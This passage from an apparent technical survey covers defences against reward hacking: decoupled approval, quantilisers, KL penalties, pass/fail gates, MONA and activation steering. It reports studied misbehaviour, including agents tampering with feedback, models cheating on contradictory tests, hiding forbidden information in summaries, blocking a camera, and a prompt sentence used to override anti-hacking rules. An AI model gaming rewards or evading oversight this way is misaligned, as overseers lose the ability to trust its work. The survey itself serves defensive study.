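where ∇ log π(k | s) is the direction that makes k more likely. This direction always averages to zero over the policy's own choices.

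Uesato and colleagues tested the method in a simulated 3D world where agents collect apples. The distance between two blocks represented the feedback, so an agent could change the feedback by moving the blocks. The researchers counted an episode as tampering if the observed feedback ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10.

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average return |
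|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradients | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradients | 6% | 13.7 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning with feedback it could not alter | 6% | 14.8 |

Q-learning and policy gradients are two standard training algorithms. Much of the improvement came from using approval, which rates each action as a whole and so gives the agent no reason to set up later opportunities to tamper. Decoupling then reduced tampering by a further 12 to 14 percentage points. The last row shows that agents sometimes moved the blocks even when this could not affect their training, so the rate probably could not fall much below 6% unless training actively discouraged tampering.

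The detector did not help because the agent learned to move each block a little at a time, which the detector missed. Most results average only two training runs. The researchers replaced the human supervisor with a network trained on the true rewards, so the ratings were far more accurate than they would likely be in a practical system.

The proof assumes that tampering changes the supervisor's rating of every action by the same amount. Uesato and colleagues consider this assumption too strong for many real settings. It fails, for example, if an action persuades the supervisor to approve of that particular action.

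For the same reason, decoupled approval cannot correct a biased scorer. The method only protects the feedback from the agent's actions. If an LLM judge overrates padding, it will still overrate a padded answer that was sampled separately from the agent's action.

### Rewards that ignore one route

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, give a more general way to cut a causal path. They call a part of the world, such as a user's political beliefs, delicate if designers find it hard to specify what they want from it and an agent could easily do harm by manipulating it. The agent's objective counts the effects of its actions on the reward, except those that pass through the delicate part. To calculate this objective, the designer replaces the delicate variable with the value it would have had if the agent had taken some default action.

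In the simplest test of the path-specific objective, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. A long path earns a reward of 1. A short path earns 10, but a person is standing on it, and the agent can push that person into a river. An agent trained in the ordinary way pushes the person. With the path-specific objective, the designer evaluates the short path as if the person were still standing there, so pushing gains nothing and the agent takes the long path. If the person falls in by accident, the agent uses the short path, because it can respond to changes in the delicate variable (here, whether the person is in the way) but has no incentive to cause them.

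Farquhar and colleagues simulated a recommendation system in which users became more interested in whatever topics they saw. Treating users' preferences as delicate slowed the drift in preferences with little loss of accuracy, but did not stop it, since even random recommendations changed what users liked. The researchers therefore add the condition that the delicate part must be stable, meaning that side effects are unlikely to do harm when the agent has no incentive to cause them. They can show that a system is unstable by finding a counterexample, but they know of no general way to prove that one is stable.

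The objective is also hard to calculate. Beyond a single time step, designers cannot measure such path-specific effects through experiments alone, so they need a simulation or further assumptions. They can simulate a trusted default policy, use a rule for how the variable normally changes, or hold it at its current value. Farquhar and colleagues show that decoupled approval is a special case of this approach in which the feedback mechanism is the delicate part.

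The same calculation would repair the four-answer example. Suppose the scorer rates each answer as if it had no padding, and its ratings depend only on padding and correctness:

| Answer | Correct | Padded | Original score | Score with padding set to "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | no | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| B | yes | yes | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| C | no | yes | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| D | no | no | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The selector now keeps A and B instead of B and C. The correct share rises from 50% to 100%, and the padded share stays at 50%, so the covariance between padding and selection is zero.

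This works only because the designer already knows that padding is the flaw and can work out how the scorer would have rated an unpadded answer. Flaws that nobody has identified keep their influence. The stability condition also matters, because if correct answers were padded more often than wrong ones, selecting for correctness would still make padding more common.

### Keeping a record for audit

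Provenance is useful even if it blocks nothing. Suppose engineers discover that a label was wrong after a loop has been running for weeks, as in Wahi's case of the missing tax clauses. A record of which decisions depended on that label would show which prompt changes to reverse. This works even if everything carries a history, as long as the history identifies particular decisions instead of repeating one general tag.

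*Cognitive Behavioral Provenance and Integrity (CBPI) for Autonomous AI Agents* (Reilly, 2026) proposes a format for such records. It is an Internet-Draft, a working document published by the Internet Engineering Task Force, a standards body. Reilly, an independent author, wrote it alone, and it has no official standing. The draft is dated 26 July 2026 and expires in January 2027.

Reilly borrows terms from behavioural psychology. Each time an agent receives a consequence that makes some behaviour more or less likely, the system records the context, the behaviour and the consequence. Whoever delivered the consequence signs the record. Each record also includes a hash of the previous one, a short code that changes if anyone edits that record. The format covers memories and self-modifying prompts as well as training, so it could treat a selector's decision to keep a candidate as a separate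 event. That would document the implicit flow without requiring a tag to follow it.

The draft analyses the whole chain because a series of small rewards can move an agent a long way without any single reward looking unusual. A copied agent starts a new chain that links to its parent's, so the copy cannot lose its history. These links could also help engineers find every descendant of a program that exploited an evaluator.

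The hashes reveal edits to existing records but not events that nobody recorded. Reilly acknowledges that the chain alone cannot prove it is complete, and so requires every consequence to pass through a monitored channel. If a coding agent found another way to learn its score, the chain would contain no record of it.

Auditors would also need more than the required fields to detect directional pressure. To calculate the covariance between a trait and selection, they have to measure the trait in both the discarded candidates and the survivors. The draft requires only a hash of each output, and nobody can tell from a hash whether an answer was padded. A loop's operators would have to store the full text of every candidate separately and link it to the chain.

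## Limiting how hard the loop can optimise

A designer who cannot find the scorer's mistakes can still limit how hard the loop optimises the score. The designer may cap how much selection can raise the probability of any outcome, stop the search early, penalise distance from the starting behaviour, or accept any result that reaches a pass mark instead of selecting the highest score. Each of these limits gives up some real improvement, because the score is usually at least partly accurate.

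### Choosing at random from the top fraction

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety research group, proposed an agent called a quantiliser, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises. A quantiliser starts from a base distribution, such as the actions a person would take or the answers a language model normally writes. It ranks the candidates by score and picks one at random from the top fraction q. With q = 0.1, each candidate in the top tenth is ten times as likely to be picked as under the base distribution, and the rest are never picked.

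No outcome can become more than 1/q times as likely, and this limits any harm that the score leaves out. Let D(a) be the probability of action a in the base distribution and Q(a) its probability under the quantiliser. If harm is never negative, then

average harm under Q = Σ Q(a) × harm(a) ≤ (1/q) × average harm under D.

The bound holds no matter which actions are harmful or how highly the scorer rates them. With q = 0.1, the once-in-1,000 exploit appears at most 1% of the time, even if it always gets the top score.

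Best-of-n has a similar cap, because it makes no answer more than n times as likely. The table compares the two rules for normally distributed scores, measured in standard deviations above the mean, and an exploit that always scores highest:

| Rule | Largest multiplier | Average score | Exploit returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantiliser, q = 0.1 | 10 | 1.75 | 1.0% |
| Best-of-10 | 10 | 1.54 | 1.0% |
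| Quantiliser, q = 0.01 | 100 | 2.67 | 10% |
| Best-of-100 | 100 | 2.51 | 9.5% |
| Best-of-1,000 | 1,000 | 3.24 | 63% |

For the same cap, the quantiliser scores higher, which agrees with Taylor's proof that quantilisers are optimal among strategies with this kind of limit. The last row shows that a designer who settles for q = 0.1 gives up almost half the score gain that best-of-1,000 would bring.

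Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, states the guarantee in terms of true value. If an action's score is never below its true value, and exceeds it by k on average across the base distribution, the quantiliser's average true value is at least its average score minus k/q. If k is 0.02 standard deviations, the guaranteed value is 1.55 for q = 0.1, 1.66 for q = 0.05 and only 0.67 for q = 0.01. Choosing q well therefore requires an estimate of k.

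The base distribution also has to be fairly safe. A quantiliser with q = 0.1 can make harmful actions up to ten times as likely, so if 5% of the base distribution's actions are harmful, it may choose a harmful one half the time. *when to use quantilization* argues for trusting human demonstrations because people should not often commit a failure themselves, even if they forget to list it in the reward. A language model's usual behaviour may not deserve the same trust. GPT-5 cheated on 54% of the repair tasks with contradictory tests in *ImpossibleBench*, and at that base rate the same quantiliser could cheat every time.

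The cap also compounds over rounds. If the survivors are copied unchanged to form the next base distribution, ten rounds with q = 0.1 could make an outcome up to ten billion times as likely, though its probability can't exceed 1. To keep the total multiplier at 10, each round could discard no more than the lowest-scoring 21%. MIRI likewise notes that ordinary quantilisers behave poorly in repeated games. Carey avoids the problem by treating a whole policy as one action.

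Carey also proves that the quantiliser's advantage depends on the direction of the scorer's errors. If the score can underrate actions without limit but overrate them only by a fixed amount, either plain optimisation or plain imitation of the base has a better guarantee. If errors in both directions are unlimited, only imitation has a guarantee.

In his experiments, quantilisers learned to imitate the highest-scoring recordings of people playing three simple games. In one, the score rewarded a hopping robot for leaning forward, and an ordinary reinforcement learner leaned until it fell over. Quantilisers achieved a higher true value than the reinforcement learner in all three games. They clearly outperformed plain imitation only in the hopping game, with q = 0.01, and did somewhat worse than it in the other two. One of those was video pinball, the only game where the theoretical guarantee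 applied. A shortage of data may explain part of this result, since the top 1% contained about 38 recordings of the hopping game but only four of pinball.

### Stopping before the true value falls

Unlike quantilisers, which limit each choice, early stopping limits how long the search runs. Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, studied when to stop, using small simulated worlds where they could calculate every policy's true value. As they optimised a faulty score harder, the true value rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. They made the faulty scores by blending the true reward with an unrelated one, so this percentage depends on the blends and worlds they chose and does not predict how often deployed systems fail.

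Their explanation is geometric. They represent each policy as a point whose coordinates are how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. All the possible policies form a solid with flat sides, and the score and the true goal each correspond to a direction in that space. An optimiser starting inside the solid moves straight in the score's direction until it reaches a side, then slides along it. Its path turns further from the score's direction with every side it meets.

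A stopping rule follows if the designer knows that the directions of the score and the true goal differ by at most an angle θ. When the path makes an angle φ with the score's direction, its angle with the true goal's direction is at most φ + θ. The true value is certain to rise while that sum is below 90°, so the optimiser should stop when the sum reaches 90°. At that point, the score is rising at sin θ times its original rate, which is half the original rate for θ = 30° and 17% of it for θ = 10°.

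The rule prevents a decline by assuming that the true goal is the worst one the angle allows. In the four-fifths of experiments without a decline, stopping early could not improve the result and could make it worse. The rule also requires a limit on θ and a world simple enough for these calculations, and the designer of a coding agent has neither. The designer could instead monitor performance on a held-out set, which might have ended the longer Codex runs in the second recitation study sooner.

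### Charging for distance from the starting behaviour

Developers who train language models by reinforcement learning often subtract a penalty for KL divergence from the original model. They maximise

average score − λ × KL divergence,

where a larger λ keeps the model closer to its original behaviour. The ideal solution multiplies the probability of each answer by exp(score/λ) and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) shows that the gain in average score equals a covariance under the original model, so developers can estimate it before training.

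That covariance has the same form as the selection term in Price's equation, with exp(score/λ) as the number of copies. The penalty therefore changes the strength of selection but does not tell wanted traits from unwanted ones. Applied to the four-answer example, it gives these results:

| λ | Padded share | Correct share |
|---|---|---|
| No optimisation | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 68% | 63% |
| 0.2 | 84% | 75% |
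| 0.1 | 96% | 89% |

A stronger penalty reduces the padding, but it also reduces the gain in correctness. Gao and colleagues found a similar limitation when they added a KL penalty to reinforcement learning. At a given divergence, the penalty raised the proxy score but did not measurably improve the gold score. It acted much like stopping early, although they warned that the result might depend on their training settings.

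KL divergence also does little to prevent rare, extreme outcomes, because it averages over all outputs. Suppose training raises the probability of an output from one in a million to one in a hundred. That output is now 10,000 times as likely, but the KL divergence is only about 0.08 nats, less than half that of choosing the better of two answers. A quantiliser with q = 0.1 would limit the same output to one in 100,000. Because of this weakness, a KL penalty can fail when errors are heavy-tailed, as Kwa and colleagues proved.

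Even a reliable limit on divergence does not show which methods are riskier. Wahi points out that an exploit may lie close to the original behaviour, while a large change may go in a direction where the scorer is accurate. For loops that rewrite prompts, he distinguishes limits on the text from limits on behaviour. PROCTOR's cap on edits limits the text but gives no useful bound on the KL divergence of the resulting answers. A designer who wants such a bound has to compare answers produced with the old and new prompts.

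Some researchers change the score itself. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) subtracts a penalty from the reward model's score when an answer looks uncertain, and does not limit how far the model can move from the original. This suits a scorer that is reliable on typical answers but fails on unusual ones. It offers less protection against familiar errors, such as scoring padded answers too highly, because the scorer may register no uncertainty about those answers.

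### Tuning the strength of selection

If developers can measure the true value of some answers, they can look for the best strength of selection directly. Khalaf and colleagues do this with an algorithm called HedgeTune. It can tune n in best-of-n, or the strength s in soft best-of-n, which draws n answers and returns each with a probability proportional to

exp(s × score).

With s = 0 the choice is random, and as s grows the rule approaches ordinary best-of-n. This hedging reduces the influence of any single overrated answer. The problem also occurs outside text. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) studies models that turn images and instructions into actions, and reports that as the pool grew, selection increasingly favoured candidates whose predicted scores were too high.

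HedgeTune converts each score to a rank between 0 and 1, pairs it with a measured true value, and looks for the setting where the expected true value stops rising. For soft best-of-n, increasing s slightly raises the expected true value as long as the covariance between score and true value within each pool, weighting each answer by its chance of being chosen, is positive on average across pools.

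Suppose that an answer is good only if its score lies between the 50th and the 95th percentile. Best-of-n then returns a good answer with probability 0.95^n − 0.5^n. This is 45% for a single draw, peaks at 75% with four candidates, which is the number HedgeTune would select, and falls to 44% with 16 and 8% with 50. A quantiliser that picks at random from the top half would return a good answer 90% of the time, so even a well-tuned selection rule may do worse than a different kind of rule for a particular flaw in the score.

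Khalaf and colleagues first tested the method on 60,000 answers to one prompt, after reversing the relation between score and true value among the highest-scoring answers. When the reversal affected only the top 5%, tuned soft selection achieved about 10% more true value than best-of-n, from around 50 candidates onward. They then used small reward models trained on the preferences of a larger one, in some cases with a quarter of the labels wrong. Where the true value achieved by best-of-n peaked and then fell, tuning recovered the peak. Where selecting for higher scores always reduced true value, the best setting was no selection.

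The main drawback is the need for true values, although Khalaf and colleagues need them only once, for calibration. They suggest getting them from an LLM judge or a more expensive reward model, but HedgeTune would then treat that model's mistakes as quality. The calibration set must also contain the flaw, and a set of 300 answers would miss the once-in-1,000 exploit 74% of the time.

HedgeTune also assumes that the true value has at most one turning point. An algorithm that searches only for a slope of zero could return the low point of the earlier curve, which falls, rises and falls again. Calculating the whole curve over the permitted range avoids this mistake.

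### A pass mark instead of a contest

A gate accepts any candidate that passes a test and rejects the rest, without looking for the highest score. The Alignment Forum post *validating against a misalignment detector is very different* argues that this is much safer than training a model to pass the same test. In its example, developers have many ideas for training a safe AI system, but only 10% of them work. Their test passes 90% of safe systems and 10% of unsafe ones.

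If the developers add a penalty for failing the test to the training objective, an unsafe system may learn to pass while remaining unsafe. The post's author expects about 10% of the systems that pass to be safe, no better than without the test. If the developers instead train a system from a randomly chosen idea, test it once, and discard it if it fails, the probability that an accepted system is safe is

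(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 50%.

If half the systems were safe, 90% of those the same gate accepted would be safe. The gate stops at the first candidate that passes, so unlike best-of-n, it does not become less reliable as the number of candidates grows. Formally, it resembles a quantiliser. In the case where 10% of ideas are safe, it passes 18% of candidates, so no candidate becomes more than 5.6 times as likely to be chosen as it was without the gate.

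This result depends on candidates that do not adapt to the gate. Suppose the generator learns from rejections, and bad candidates become better at passing while good ones still pass 90% of the time:

| Bad candidates that pass | Good share accepted from an even pool | Good share accepted when 10% are good |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 50% |
| 30% | 75% | 25% |
| 50% | 64% | 17% |
| 90% | 50% | 10% |

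In the last row, the gate has become useless, even though its recorded pass rate would rise. PROCTOR's Teacher is vulnerable to this kind of adaptation because it returns its objections to the optimiser. Developers can also cause it by studying which ideas failed before choosing the next one. The post concedes that real validation works partly this way, but argues that it still overfits far less than direct training does.

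A gate can weaken even if nobody learns from the rejections, because a loop that breeds from survivors changes the pool. The first pass removes the bad candidates that the test can detect. If descendants inherit the faults that it cannot detect, a second pass removes nothing more, and a pool that is 90% good after one round stays at 90% as long as good and bad candidates reproduce at the same rate. If the undetected faults also raise the main score enough for bad candidates to leave 10% more copies per round than good ones, bad candidates make up half the pool after about 23 rounds.

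Several independent tests would help. With two tests of the same quality, the share of accepted systems that are safe rises from 50% to 90% in the original example, though each acceptance then takes about 11 candidates instead of between five and six. Tests that miss the same problems would not produce this gain. A reader of the post raised a similar problem with the candidates: if safe training is either easy or very hard, most ideas will succeed or fail together, and trying more of them will help little.

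*when is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to the post, objects to the sharp division between training and validation because ordinary training objectives already contain many measures that correlate with safety. It recommends training on some of these measures and holding others back. The gate's arithmetic supports holding back at least one, because training on a test can raise its pass rate among unsafe systems and so destroy its value as evidence.

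### Rewarding one step at a time

Karwowski and colleagues also found that the decline was less severe for short-sighted agents, which give little weight to later rewards. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind turned short-sightedness into a training method in *MONA*, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with the rewards that follow it, so an agent can learn to prepare an exploit in one step and collect the reward in a later one. MONA credits each action only with

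reward for this step + the overseer's approval of this step.

The overseer supplies the foresight by judging whether the action is likely to be useful later. The agent can therefore learn to plan, but only in ways the overseer recognises as good before seeing the outcome.

The researchers tested MONA in three settings. In the first, a language model wrote tests for a program and then the program itself, and was rewarded when the program passed. Ordinary training taught it to write tests that were too easy. In the second, a model summarised a loan application and then made a decision, with a reward that favoured using information it was supposed to leave out. Ordinary training taught it to hide that information in the summary. In the third, an agent in a grid world pushed boxes into a hole, and ordinary training taught it to block a camera that would otherwise have ended the task. MONA avoided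 these multi-step exploits in all three settings without a detector for them.

MONA does not prevent exploits that raise the reward within a single step, such as padding an answer for an LLM judge. It also gives up good strategies whose value the overseer cannot foresee. The researchers built the three settings around known exploits, so the results show that the method can work but not how much it would reduce performance in a long coding project.

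An outer selection loop can undo this short-sightedness. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, studied agents that learned only from their immediate reward. In their simplest test, an agent could accept a lower reward now to receive a higher one in the next step. If giving up 1 unit of reward now brings 2 in the next step, the learning rule discourages the sacrifice because it counts only the immediate loss, but an agent that always makes the sacrifice earns 1 more per step than an agent that never does.

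The researchers then added population-based training, which runs several learners in parallel and periodically replaces the weakest with copies of the strongest. This outer loop compared the learners' accumulated rewards, so it favoured those that happened to make the sacrifice, and short-sighted learners began to act as if they valued the future. In a simulation of content recommendation, the same outer loop led to larger changes in the users. Moving learners between copies of the environment reduced the effect, because a learner no longer benefited from the conditions it had created.

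The same risk applies to MONA. If developers train several agents with it and keep the one with the highest total reward, they select for any multi-step exploit that has appeared by chance. The strength of this selection pressure depends on how much the agents differ and how often the developers choose among them. To preserve MONA's restriction, developers would also have to choose agents by approval of their separate steps, not by final results.

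### Steering the model as it works

A designer can also change the generator so that fewer of its candidates are exploits. Meek, Cox and colleagues did this with activation steering, which changes a language model's internal activity while it writes (*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, 2026). They used Qwen3.5-27B, an open model, on the altered programming tasks from *ImpossibleBench*.

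They first looked for a direction in the model's activity that separated moments when it chose to cheat from moments when it declined. They tried two main ways of using such a direction. Addition shifts the activity by the same amount at every token. Capping intervenes only when the activity goes too far in the cheating direction. If p is the current position along that direction and τ the threshold, capping replaces p with

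min(p, τ).

The researchers also trained directions to make honest statements more likely and cheating statements less likely. For comparison, they simply added written rules against reward hacking to the prompt. Each setting had 60 runs on altered tasks and 60 on the original versions:

| Intervention | Cheated | Submitted honestly | Solved the original task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27% | 60% | 75% |
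| Written rules in the prompt | 2% | 78% | 77% |
| Capping, cheat-or-decline direction | 0% | 85% | 73% |
| Capping, trained direction | 2% | 75% | 63% |
| Addition, trained direction | 0% | 92% | 82% |

The table shows one setting for each method. The prompt alone removed almost all the cheating, and the difference between 2% and 0% is a single run. The rise in solved tasks from 75% to 82% is also weak evidence, because Meek and colleagues tried 20 steering settings on these tasks. If all 20 were equally good and their results were independent, the best result would be about 10 percentage points above the true rate by chance.

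They argue that steering is harder to override than a prompt. When they added a sentence telling the model to disregard any rule that prevented it from passing the tests, most of the benefit of the written rules disappeared. But they did not give a steered model the same instruction, so this comparison shows that prompts are fragile but does not show that steering is more robust.

Steering had clearer side effects on 309 requests that did not involve programming. The strongest setting reduced reward hacking from 42% to 6% but raised the share of degenerate answers from 4% to 11%. A milder setting reduced hacking to 28%, and 1% of answers were degenerate. The cheat-or-decline direction partly reflected how close the model was to finishing its turn, so some of its effect may come from making the model submit sooner. The study covers one model, and another language model labelled the examples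 of cheating.

Steering does not change how the loop selects programs, so even a low rate of cheating may be too high for a long search. If 2% of attempts at an impossible task involve cheating, a loop that keeps any passing program has a 64% chance of finding an exploit within 50 independent attempts. Seeing no cheating in 60 runs is still consistent with a rate of about 4%, which would raise that chance to 87%.

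### What each limit needs to know

These methods make different demands on the designer's knowledge of the scorer's errors:

| Limit | What the designer needs to know | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Quantiliser | The average unscored harm in the base distribution | The base is unsafe, or rounds compound |
| Early stopping | How far the score's direction can differ from the goal's | The limit is wrong, or the world is too complex to calculate |
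| KL penalty | Whether extreme errors are rare enough | The errors have heavy tails |
| HedgeTune | The true value of a sample of answers | The sample misses the flaw |
| Gate | How often good and bad candidates pass | The generator adapts to the test |
| MONA | Whether the overseer can judge a step in advance | The exploit takes one step, or an outer loop selects on results |
| Activation steering | Labelled examples of the exploit | The exploit is of a new kind, or the loop makes many attempts |

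The quantiliser requires the least knowledge of individual errors, but the designer has to know the base distribution well. HedgeTune requires the most, and a designer who could easily measure the true value of every answer would not need the imperfect score. For an unattended loop that nobody can calibrate in this way, the most practical combination may be a cap on the total multiplier across all rounds, followed by a gate applied only once, at the end.
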